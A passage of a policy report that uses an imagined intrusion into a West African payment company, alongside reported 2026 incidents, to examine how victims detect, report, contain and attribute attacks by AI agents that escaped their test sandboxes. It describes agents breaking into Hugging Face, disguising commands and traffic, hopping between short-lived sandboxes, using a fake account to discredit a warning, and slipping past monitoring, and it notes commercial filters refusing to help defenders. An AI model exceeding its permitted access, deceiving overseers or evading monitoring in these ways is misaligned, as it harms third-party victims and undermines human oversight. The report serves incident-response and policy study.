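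The list also gives a victim little information about a team's current condition. Sudan is on it, and civil war broke out there in 2023.

### Staff, tools and skills

The payment company would need the police as well as the CSIRT, and the best recent figures are about the police. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African countries in 2025, and 36 replied. The response rate was 94 per cent in West Africa, 85 per cent in southern Africa, 63 per cent in Central Africa and 56 per cent in East Africa.

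Of the police agencies that replied to the survey, 94 per cent (34 out of 36, if each country counts once) said that their digital forensics tools were insufficient. This means that they had too few tools or the wrong ones, not that they had none. About 78 per cent also reported inadequate budgets, equipment and specialist staff. About six countries, or 17 per cent, had cybercrime units of more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than 10.

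These are the agencies' own answers, and a police unit that hopes for donor money has some reason to stress what it lacks. INTERPOL says it checked the findings against data from security companies to eliminate reporting bias. That data may help verify how much ransomware there is in a country, but it can't show how many investigators a police force employs. Thirteen countries didn't reply, and if the weakest forces were the least likely to reply, the true position is worse than the survey suggests.

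Only 22 per cent of forensic units had a working knowledge of threats that involve AI, and 8 per cent of intelligence analysts had advanced expertise in AI. This shortage matters less to a victim of an AI agent than it seems, because the imagined agent got in through a weak password, and an investigator who can read ordinary server logs could follow most of what it did. Expertise in AI would matter more later, when somebody has to judge the lab's transcripts.

 

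INTERPOL's findings on cooperation are harder to interpret. The text describes coordination between response teams as high in East Africa, moderate in West Africa, mixed in southern Africa and underdeveloped in Central Africa, but the chart beside it shows how countries rate cooperation between their police and their response teams. Since little more than half of the East African countries replied, the good rating there may not hold for the rest.

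Response teams also have staffing problems. Shadowserver has found national CSIRTs whose employees lacked the skill to use free data and tools, though it doesn't say how many. It adds that most government teams can't match private-sector salaries, and suggests internships and temporary postings of experienced people from private companies. Shadowserver has an interest in teams using its reports, but its complaint is plausible, because free data is of little use to a team without staff who can interpret it.

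### The first 48 hours in three countries

Suppose the payment company reads the lab's message on Monday 27 July, 117 days after the intrusion, and asks for help at once. Somebody has to check that the message is genuine, because an unexpected email about stolen passwords looks a lot like a scam. The company can cancel the passwords itself, but it may need help to copy any logs that remain on the servers in the capital, look for anything the agent left behind, and persuade the cloud company to keep its records of who opened the database.

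In Togo, the victim would call CERT.tg. The company Cyber Defense Africa runs this team for the national cybersecurity agency. The team's mission covers businesses and citizens as well as the state, so it should accept the case. Through FIRST, CERT.tg could probably find someone who knows the lab's security staff and confirm the message within hours. It offers courses in forensics, which suggests that it has people who could copy the logs on the first day. By the second day, it might have a rough timeline and have asked the national team in the European country to help with the database records, but it couldn't force anyone there to hand them over.

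A capable team also can't guarantee that customers will get their money back. Côte d'Ivoire's national team is also a FIRST member, but Shadowserver reports that CinetPay, an Ivorian payment processor, owes its customers more than $1 million after a breach.

The Gambia is a middling case. ITU helped set up its national team, which was not a member of FIRST in February 2026. The team receives Shadowserver's reports and belongs to a programme that provides software for handling them, free for the first year. In 2022 hackers reportedly took two terabytes of data from the country's central bank and demanded $2.5 million. In the first 48 hours the team could probably advise the company to cancel its passwords and save its logs, and warn other firms. It might have to go through AfricaCERT or a neighbouring team to confirm the lab's message. It is uncertain whether the team could analyse the servers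 itself, and if it had to bring in outside specialists, they might not start within the two days.

Guinea-Bissau is not on Dominioni and Hinkel's list. ITU has assessed whether the country is ready for a national incident response team but doesn't record having set one up. A payment company there could ask for help from the police, the telecommunications regulator or the regional central bank, which has its headquarters in Dakar. None of them has incident response as its main job, and the company could easily spend the first day finding out which of them was willing to help.

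AfricaCERT could act as the team of last resort. It could check the message and find a volunteer or a foreign team to give advice. But Dominioni and Hinkel describe that role as covering networks in the region of AFRINIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Africa, which would include the servers in the capital but not the database in Europe. AfricaCERT also could not order anybody to save evidence. Unless the company could afford a private security firm, it would have to copy its own logs and write to the cloud provider itself, with advice by telephone.

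## Detection: how the victim would find out

The agent broke into the payment company on 1 April, and the lab sent its message on 27 July. Between those dates, the payment company, the national CSIRT, the cloud company and the lab each had a chance to discover the break-in.

In one respect, a test agent is harder to notice than a criminal. Criminals usually want money and reveal themselves when they ask for it. A 2022 ransomware attack on the Electricity Company of Ghana was obvious because customers could not buy power for several days. Shadowserver also monitors the websites where ransomware groups name their victims, and reports what it finds to national CSIRTs and the police. The imagined agent was only trying to obtain a flag. It made no demand and sold nothing, so no customer would have called about a strange payment.

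### The company's own monitoring

The payment company's web server can record the address the agent came from and the pages it requested, and its database can record the login and the request for several hundred customer records. But the agent used valid passwords, so its activity looked like that of an employee or the company's own application. The intrusion stands out only if someone has set an alarm for logins from unfamiliar addresses or unusually large requests, and someone responds when it goes off.

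Hugging Face detected the attack in July without knowing whose agents it was dealing with. Several layers of its security software gave signals during the attack, but the company didn't connect them or raise their priority as it should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the victim's own reconstruction. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

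The attack on Hugging Face also produced much more detectable activity than the imagined one would. The reconstruction shows 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, while an agent that only had to guess a weak password and read one database might need a few dozen requests.

Hugging Face couldn't have reconstructed all this from its own records. In the passage that Schneier quotes, the company explains that during the attack it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they were using as a base, and that it matched these with its own platform's logs. The agents had also disguised their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, and the analysts found the rest by reproducing the agents' encryption key. A small payment company would probably have neither the agents' logs nor anyone who could break the encryption.

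The victim could still afford some protection. One cheap method is to leave a false password among the real ones and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries it, since nobody has an honest reason to use it. The agent in this scenario copied passwords from the web application and then tried them, so it might well have set off such an alarm on 1 April.

### Outside data sent to the national CSIRT

A national CSIRT can learn a good deal about a private company's servers from outside, though it can't see inside them. Much of the data the West African teams receive comes from Shadowserver, which collects it mainly by scanning the internet, running decoys and taking over addresses that criminals used.

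Shadowserver runs more than 150 scans a day. It contacts about 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses, along with roughly two billion addresses of the newer IPv6 type that it takes from lists. The replies indicate what kind of device or program is at each address, whether it has a known flaw, and whether it is needlessly exposed to the internet. Sometimes a reply also reveals something an intruder left behind, such as a web shell (a small program that accepts commands through a web page).

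The decoys are about 2,700 sensors in data centres and other places around the world. Each looks like a real machine with a weakness. When someone attacks one, it logs what they do, which helps identify where attacks come from and which flaws they use.

Taking over criminals' addresses is called sinkholing. Malicious software on an infected machine usually contacts a server that its makers control. Shadowserver gets control of that server's address, for instance through a court order or by buying a web domain that the criminals haven't yet registered. Infected machines then contact Shadowserver instead, which shows that they are infected. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Shadowserver counted an average of more than 80,000 infected addresses a day in the ECOWAS countries, with the most in Nigeria.

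Shadowserver sorts this data by country and sends free daily reports to 201 national CSIRTs, which cover 175 countries. In ECOWAS, the teams of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo receive them. Each team then has to warn the owners of the machines listed. Companies can also subscribe to reports on their own networks.

The reports are useful before an attack because they show a company which of its systems are exposed. They would probably have missed the imagined intrusion. Shadowserver's scans are non-intrusive, so they would have found the same working login page on 1 April and 2 April, with no sign that the password was weak or that an outsider had used it. The agent installed nothing, so there was no web shell to find and no infected machine to contact a sinkhole. It also went straight to one company, so it never connected to a decoy.

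An agent that searches more widely isn't much easier to catch. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 targets. If it had picked them at random from the 3.7 billion older (IPv4) addresses, and each of the 2,700 decoy sensors had one address, the expected number of decoys among its targets would be about 0.007 (9,000 × 2,700 ÷ 3.7 billion). The chance of hitting even one would therefore be less than 1 per cent. A decoy that was hit would have recorded the address the attack came from, but not the name of the company that the model eventually broke into.

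Shadowserver assigns each address to the country where the machine appears to be, and the payment company's database is in Europe. If the database server had an obvious flaw, the warning would go to the European country's CSIRT, which has no particular reason to know that the customers are West African. The team in the capital would see only the web servers.

The national teams in Britain and the Dominican Republic offer a service that could reduce this gap. Organisations give the team their internet addresses and domain names and get automatic warnings about them. A West African team could presumably ask companies to list their machines abroad as well. The list would need regular updating, though, because a database in a large cloud may not have a fixed address of its own.

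Accurate data helps only if someone acts on it. In late 2023 attackers put an implant called Bad Candy on thousands of Cisco network devices around the world. A year or more later, Shadowserver was still finding it on an average of just under 500 devices in ECOWAS countries, most of them in Côte d'Ivoire, whose national cybersecurity team receives Shadowserver's daily reports. In Australia, which had the same implant, officials ran a national campaign against it. They wrote to the owners of infected devices, or to their internet providers when they couldn't identify the owners, and tracked the decline in infections over several months.

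### Platforms, registries and passers-by

A platform's operators can see what people publish on it. PyPI quickly removed the malicious package that Anthropic's model had uploaded, but the removal didn't alert the security company whose credentials the model had stolen. The company learned of the theft from Anthropic.

Other platforms noticed less. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including sites for sharing text and files. Noze points out that alarms based on a website's reputation don't detect such traffic, because these sites have good reputations.

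An observant outsider sometimes detects an attack better than software does. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who challenged the agent's code on GitHub during AISI's test as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned the project's maintainer that the code would install malware, and the agent then used a second false account to discredit the warning. This kind of detection depends on strangers being able to see what the agent is doing, which they can't on a private payment server.

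The cloud company in the imagined case might notice a login from an unfamiliar country. But payment companies have staff who travel and suppliers who connect from abroad, and several hundred records is a small amount of data. The cloud company also has good reasons not to read its customers' databases. It is unlikely to have treated one login with the right password as an attack.

### The lab's review of its transcripts

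The lab's transcripts are the fullest record of what the agent did, so the lab can find an intrusion by searching them, without the victim's cooperation. Once Anthropic searched its transcripts, it found three incidents by the next day, so the months of delay came mostly from not having searched earlier. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

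A search can still miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for runs in which a model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment, its first pass missed the incident from January. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face attack to improve its monitoring software. That should make similar behaviour easier to find, but it is less certain to help with behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

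Different teams inside a lab may also each know only part of what happened. When OpenAI's staff investigated the damaged package store on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had noticed it in May. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

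If an evaluator ran the test, the lab may not have the transcripts. Staff at UK AISI began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of their alert on 28 July, but OpenAI did not learn that its model was involved until AISI told it on 3 August. In the imagined case, the lab can search the transcripts itself. If only the evaluator had them, the payment company would depend on a firm it was even less likely to have heard of.

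Transcripts also don't record what happens after the run ends. They show which passwords the agent copied, but not whether somebody else later found those passwords where the agent had left them. The victim's logs might show that, if they still exist.

### How long the logs last

EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) asks companies whether their logs would survive long enough to reconstruct what an agent did. For the payment company, that depends on how long it keeps each entry. An entry from 1 April would be 114 days old on 24 July, so the company would no longer have it if it keeps entries for less than 114 days.

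| Logs kept for | Entries from 1 April deleted on | Position on 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15 April | Gone for 100 days |
| 30 days | 1 May | Gone for 84 days |
| 90 days | 30 June | Gone for 24 days |
| One year | 1 April 2027 | 251 days left |

Fourteen days is a realistic figure. On Debian and Ubuntu, two operating systems that many servers use, the default settings for common web server software keep logs for two weeks. A company that had never changed those settings would have lost the record before the end of April.

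Companies that handle payment cards should have logs that go back further, because the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires them to keep audit logs for at least twelve months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. A company that followed the standard would still have the entries from 1 April, though perhaps in an archive. The standard may not cover a company that deals only in mobile money.

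Some African states also have retention laws, but these mostly concern communications companies. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 requires service providers to keep traffic data and subscriber information for two years. South Africa's interception law provides for telecommunications companies to store communications records for three to five years. At best, such records would show that an outside address connected to the payment company's server on 1 April, but not which customers' details the agent read.

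Which database logs exist depends on what the payment company set up with its cloud provider. Amazon's cloud, for example, keeps a free 90-day history of administrative actions by default, but that history doesn't include individual database queries. If the company never turned on query logging, it would have no record of those queries.

A 90-day limit on keeping logs would also have been too short for several real victims. OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face on 13 May, and OpenAI published its technical report on that day's events on 26 August, 105 days later. Anthropic found a January incident in August, at least six months after it happened. Keeping logs for a year would have covered both, and text logs of a small web application don't take up much space.

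### How long intrusions usually go unnoticed

The best-known figures for how long detection takes come from security companies, and they differ widely. Google's Mandiant reported a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery for the cases it investigated in 2024. When an outsider other than the attacker told the victim, the median was 26 days. IBM's 2024 study, based on interviews at 604 breached organisations, found that identifying a breach took an average of 194 days.

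The figures differ partly because a few very long cases raise an average but hardly affect a median. Mandiant's cases also include many ransomware attacks, where the attackers announce themselves within days. Both companies could count only intrusions that someone eventually found. The imagined company's 114 days are about ten times Mandiant's median but shorter than IBM's average.

Neither figure provides much information about West Africa. Mandiant groups Africa with Europe and the Middle East, and IBM's sample includes South Africa but isn't designed to represent the continent. The Bad Candy infections are indirect evidence that intruders' software can remain on West African networks for a long time. They don't show how long, because attackers may have reinfected some devices after their owners cleaned them, and some owners may have known about the infection and done nothing.

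### Is the lab the likeliest to notice?

The imagined payment company would not have detected the agent on its own, because the agent's activity looked legitimate from outside and the company wasn't watching from inside. In the most similar cases from 2026, neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had detected anything.

The claim is weaker for other kinds of victim. Hugging Face found the main attack on itself, and volunteers found many of the traces on public websites. Even the likeliest way of finding out may still be unlikely. Anthropic hadn't searched its old transcripts before OpenAI's disclosure, and a lab that expects bad publicity or a lawsuit has some reason not to search. EDRM lists models from four developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the disclosures of late July and early August. Other labs run hacking tests too, and they may have reported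 nothing because nothing happened or because nobody looked.

How long a lab keeps its transcripts matters as much as how long the victim keeps its logs. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after six months, a victim without logs would have had no way to find out.

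## Notice and containment: who must be told and who can stop the agent

On 24 July the Californian lab learns from its transcripts that its agent broke into the payment company. It could tell its own regulator, the payment company or an authority in the West African state. The new AI laws deal almost entirely with notice to the regulator. None of those in California, New York or the European Union requires the lab to notify the payment company or the CSIRT in that state's capital.

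### Telling the regulator

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It obliges developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury;
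- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

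An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify for mandatory reporting only under the deception rule. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that rule to the Hugging Face attack and found it uncertain whether the attack met any part of it. In July they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The independent review in August found that some agents had disguised commands in their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. But the developer would still have to accept that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest part to satisfy.

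California's officials have taken a narrow view of the law. At a hearing on 10 August, before the independent review came out, a deputy director of the emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local also says that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or DseWiki incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the law's exclusion for tests when it says that the exclusion covers the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the deception rule, and only to tests designed to provoke deception.

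It is hard to know whether any lab has reported anything to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four triggers but a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it didn't bind anyone during the 2026 incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law with the same definition.

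The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident can count without physical injury if it seriously harms property or breaches EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after the lab learns that its model was involved.

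Lawyers disagree about how far these rules reach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even the Hugging Face attack was reportable. One difficulty is that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and an unreleased model in an internal test arguably isn't on any market.

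OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no report on DseWiki or RubyGems. This suggests that the company interprets "serious" narrowly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about their summer incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. A West African government that found the same documents insufficient would have no comparable power to request more.

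### Telling the victim

Data-breach laws require notice to the people whose data an intruder took, even if nobody was injured, but they generally bind the organisation that held the data. California, for example, gives a business that suffers a breach 30 days to tell the Californians affected. In the imagined case, that kind of duty would fall on the payment company, which doesn't know about the breach.

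Zick (2026) concludes in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* that it isn't yet clear whether a company whose AI causes a breach of somebody else's systems must also give notice. Because nobody broke into the lab, it would be hard to argue under most breach laws that the lab became responsible for the customer records once it had copies of them in its transcripts.

Keeping the database in Europe doesn't help much with notice. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a cloud company to tell its customer about a breach once it becomes aware of it, but the cloud company here saw only a login with a valid password. Renting servers in Europe also doesn't by itself bring an African company under the GDPR.

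A contract could fill the gap. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that start in the supplier's systems and reach theirs. But the payment company has no agreement with the lab or the evaluator, and most of the real victims had none that applied to them as victims.

In 2026, victims depended largely on the labs' willingness to tell them. Anthropic handled this fairly well once it had looked into what happened. It wrote to its victims before it published its account, and by then it had reached all but one of them.

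### Telling the victim state

When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, the victim was part of the government, so telling the victim was almost the same as telling the state. Telling a private victim does not inform the state, and none of these laws requires a lab to tell a foreign government or its CSIRT.

Under SB 53, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of customer records would not trigger this requirement. The law doesn't limit notice to American authorities, so if an agent were disabling a hospital in Accra, the appropriate authority could well be Ghanaian.

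Regulators have limited freedom to share what they receive. California may send reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government. New York may, at its discretion, send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase that does not exclude foreign ones. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. An African state could seek such an agreement, but Arnold and Llerena have the United States in mind, and their case for sharing mentions only its "close allies".

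The payment company or its government could also report the incident directly to California's emergency office, because SB 53 accepts reports from members of the public. The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public.

### What African laws ask of the victim

African reporting laws mostly require whoever runs the attacked system to report the incident. Ghana's Cybersecurity Act of 2020 gives owners of critical information infrastructure 24 hours from detecting an incident to report it. The Act might well cover a payment company, since Ghana treats banking and finance as a critical sector. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act, as amended in 2024, allows 72 hours from detection.

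Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 requires a report within 24 hours of the intrusion itself, and failure to report can mean a fine or up to two years in prison. Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 requires notice within 24 hours of a security breach. Read literally, that deadline also runs from the breach rather than its discovery.

The table applies each deadline to the imagined case, as if the company were in each country in turn. It also assumes that every law is in force and covers the intrusion, which is doubtful for the EU rules and almost certainly wrong for the two American ones.

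| Law | Who reports to whom | Clock starts when | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Lab to the Department of Financial Services | Lab reasonably believes there was an incident | 27 July |
| EU code of practice | Lab to the AI Office | Lab learns that its model was involved | 29 July |
| California, SB 53 | Lab to the Office of Emergency Services | Lab discovers the incident | 8 August |
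| Ghana, Cybersecurity Act | Victim to its sector's CSIRT or the national one | Victim detects the intrusion | 28 July |
| Nigeria, Cybercrimes Act | Victim to the national CSIRT | Victim detects the intrusion | 30 July |
| Kenya, Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act | Victim to the national cybercrime committee | Intrusion happens | 2 April |
| Zambia, Data Protection Act | Victim to the Data Protection Commissioner | Breach happens | 2 April |

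A Kenyan victim would therefore have missed its deadline 116 days before it heard from the lab. A court would presumably hesitate to punish a company for not reporting something it didn't know about. But the wording gives a company that finds out late a reason to keep quiet, which defeats the purpose of a reporting law. Nigeria had the same problem until 2024 because its deadline was seven days from the attack.

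The Nigerian and Kenyan provisions also concern attacks that interfere with the working of "another" computer system, so quietly copying records may fall outside them. The victim would then have to report under data protection law, which in both countries gives it 72 hours after it learns of the breach.

These two provisions might cover the lab if read literally, because they apply to anyone who operates a computer system, and the lab's agent attacked another system. A Nigerian or Kenyan court probably wouldn't read them that way. Even if it did, it's hard to see how it would enforce a fine on a company with no office in the country.

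### How a message could get to the capital

A lab that wants to give notice has several routes, and it makes sense to try them in roughly this order.

1. It writes to the company directly. Some companies publish a security contact in a small text file at a standard place on their website. Others have only a customer service address.
2. It looks up who holds the internet addresses that the agent attacked. Regional registries keep public records of this, often with an "abuse address" for complaints. AFRINIC, the African registry, has traditionally recommended an abuse address without requiring one. The address may also belong to a hosting company, which would have to forward the message to its customer. For the database, the lab would write to the cloud company's abuse desk.
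3. It contacts the national CSIRT. FIRST publishes a directory of its member teams, so the team in Togo would be easy to find and the one in The Gambia less so.
4. It asks AfricaCERT, which can find a contact in the country or act as the team of last resort.
5. It asks its home government to approach the victim state.

The home government has a tool that the lab doesn't, a global directory of points of contact for serious cyber incidents, which the UN opened in May 2024. Only governments can use it, and participation is voluntary. Each participating state can name a diplomat and a technical official, and more than 100 states had done so by the end of 2024. The UN's disarmament office regularly tests the directory with "pings", which contacts only have to acknowledge, and in 2025 it also ran a simulation of a real exchange. A ping shows that somebody reads the mailbox, but it is weaker evidence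 that the diplomat who reads it knows whom to call about a hacked payment company.

That last step often fails. Dominioni and Hinkel found that some national CSIRTs have no working relationship with their own foreign ministry. Some also answer requests from abroad only when the incident is spreading to networks they're responsible for. The American team might thus feel little urgency about an intrusion that ended in April and harmed nobody in the United States. (Treaties on cybercrime add their own contact points, but those exist mainly for the police.)

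### Can notice come too early?

Some people worry that quick notice does harm. SB 53 keeps incident reports secret because publishing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response. A message about an unpatched flaw could leak to people who would exploit it. OpenAI told the vendor of its package store about the flaw its agents had found, and the vendor's other customers were safer if nobody else heard about it before it was fixed. Notice may also harm the victim. Customers could withdraw their money from a payment company on a rumour that somebody had hacked it. In some countries the victim might be a newspaper or an opposition group that doesn't want its government to know what was on its servers.

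These concerns justify care about who learns what, but they are weak reasons for not telling the victim. A first message to the payment company needs only the dates, the systems involved, the passwords to cancel and a request to save the logs. It needn't describe any flaw that another company has yet to fix. Response teams can also restrict sharing with a set of labels maintained by FIRST, the strictest of which limits a message to its named recipients. If the victim is an opposition group, the lab could ask the group before telling the state.

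Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar compromise for regulators, with a simple notice first and a full report once the incident is over. They think many incidents could have fairly relaxed deadlines. That may work for regulators, who mostly want to learn from incidents, but a victim whose stolen passwords still work needs to be told sooner.

### Proposals for a wider duty

Several proposals would widen reporting. Arnold and Llerena want reports on events that are unexpected or that reveal a security failure, even when nobody is hurt, and want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California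 to toughen the AI law it once fought*. After a hearing in October, California lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Of these ideas, this comes closest to notifying a victim state, but each government would have to obtain the reports itself.

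A direct duty to notify could be short. A lab that has good reason to believe its agent entered somebody else's system would have to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours. If the owner didn't reply within a few days, the lab would have to tell the national CSIRT, or AfricaCERT where there is none. California could enforce this against a Californian lab without a treaty, wherever the victim was. Breach laws already impose a similar duty, often requiring a company that stores another's data to tell the owner about a breach.

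The main risk is that such a duty would give labs another reason not to search their transcripts. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about risk assessments, and they propose minimum requirements for the assessment itself. A similar rule here would require labs to review the transcripts of every hacking test within a fixed time, whether or not they suspected anything.

### Who can stop the agent

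Only the lab or the evaluator can end the test while it is running. AISI did so within about an hour of its alert. Everyone else can at most take away something the agent is using.

The victim can cancel passwords and disconnect machines. A cloud company can suspend an account the agent is using as a base, and a package registry can remove malicious code. These steps may not contain a persistent agent for long. In a description quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face said its attackers worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and moved their command channel between public services.

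A national CSIRT can warn other organisations and ask internet providers to block an address. In Nigeria and Kenya, the authorities that receive incident reports may also propose that the victim isolate its systems. Blocking would only partly help the payment company, because only the agent's traffic to the web servers enters the country. Its traffic to the database goes from the test environment to Europe, so no provider in West Africa can block it.

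If the payment company had noticed the intrusion on 1 April, it would also have needed to know whom to call. SB 53 requires a lab to publish a way to contact it when it releases a model. That is of little use until the victim knows which lab to contact, and the law doesn't require a phone number that someone answers at night.

By 27 July the run is long over, so containment means dealing with what remains. The payment company has to cancel the stolen passwords and check whether anyone else used them. The lab has to find any accounts or files that its agent left on other services. It should also restrict access to the several hundred customer records still in its transcripts, but not delete them yet, because they are evidence.

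### AI tools for the defenders

Hugging Face had to analyse its attack logs with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the filters on commercial models could not tell a defender from an attacker. Willison calls it infuriating that the agents attacked with their filters off while the victim couldn't get help from similar models.

The problem soon came up on the mailing list of the African Network Operators' Group. Velvindron (2026), in *Sovereign ai for cybersecurity work (huggingface-openai incident) and lessons learned*, asked members to imagine a leading model blocking requests from an African defender of critical infrastructure in the middle of an incident. He feared that American export restrictions could have the same effect as oversensitive filters. His group, cyberstorm.mu, had therefore tested a model on its own hardware. Under supervision, three students from the University of Mauritius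 used it to help find malicious code in PyPI packages. He noted that the code wasn't disguised, which made the job quicker.

That is one engineer's post and a fairly easy test, so it doesn't show how widely African engineers share the worry. The worry is still reasonable. Anyone can download an open model for free, but a CSIRT that struggles to pay salaries may not be able to afford the hardware to run a large one. The imagined payment company could manage without that hardware, but the victim of an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face could not.

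The lab could offer to help by giving the victim's responders access to a model with the filters off, or by analysing the logs itself. Either way, the victim would be relying on the lab or its model to check the lab's account of what happened, so the victim would be wise to have somebody else check the results.

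## Attribution: tracing an intrusion to a lab

The payment company learns whose agent broke in from the lab's message of 27 July. Without such a message, the company and its national CSIRT would have to work that out themselves, which even Hugging Face didn't manage to do alone.

### Four questions

Technical attribution covers four questions, and an investigator may be able to answer one of them and know nothing about the others.

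| Question | Evidence | Who holds it in the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine did the intrusion come from? | Addresses and times in server logs, and the hosting company's customer records | The payment company and the cloud companies |
| Which model chose the commands? | The transcript and the settings of the run | The lab and the evaluator |
| Which organisation ran the model? | Accounts, bills and contracts for the test | The evaluator, the lab and whoever hosts the test machines |
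| Did a person intend the intrusion? | The prompt, the network settings, alerts and staff messages | The lab and the evaluator |

The payment company has part of the evidence for the question about machines and none for the rest.

An investigator can easily mistake the maker of a model for the organisation running it. In AISI's test, a model made by Anthropic took nearly all the harmful actions, but a British government institute was running it. An investigator who recognised the model and looked no further would have blamed a company in California. The maker of an open-weight model may not even know who has a copy.

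The prompt is the best evidence of what the lab intended. In the imagined case, it named a made-up company and ruled out internet access, so it's unlikely that anyone meant the agent to attack a real company, though staff could still have been careless. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, but its staff had let a test continue after an alert in June, and an investigator would want to know what they understood at the time.

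### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew a good deal about how the intruder worked and thought the agent ran on software built for security research. It couldn't tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions, and it named no suspect.

Hugging Face's logs may already have contained some clues. On 10 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, the site turned some of the agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so requests from its servers were presumably nothing unusual. The intruder's choice of data was odder, because a thief with access to much other data would have had little reason to pick it. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently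 connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym.

OpenAI held the other half of the evidence. On 20 July its responders were going through files they had preserved from the agents' storage account at "Organization 1", found Hugging Face credentials and got in touch. The two companies then found three matches:

- Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them.
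- The network name of OpenAI's package store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the same Organization 1 account.

On their own, the matching credentials showed that OpenAI's agents possessed stolen credentials, but not that the agents had stolen them. A credential is typically a long random string, so two companies won't both have it by chance, but a third party might have it too. Agents had found some Hugging Face logins on the open internet, and some of the files in the storage account were publicly accessible. OpenAI's report says only that the matching credentials made a connection possible.

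The server name connected the intruder to a machine inside OpenAI, although someone trying to frame the company could have planted it. The storage account appeared in both investigations, and OpenAI had found it while tracing an attack on its own systems. Together, the three matches are hard to explain innocently.

Wijk and colleagues later found in the transcripts that the timing also matched. On 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the intruder out, agents noticed that their Hugging Face credentials no longer worked.

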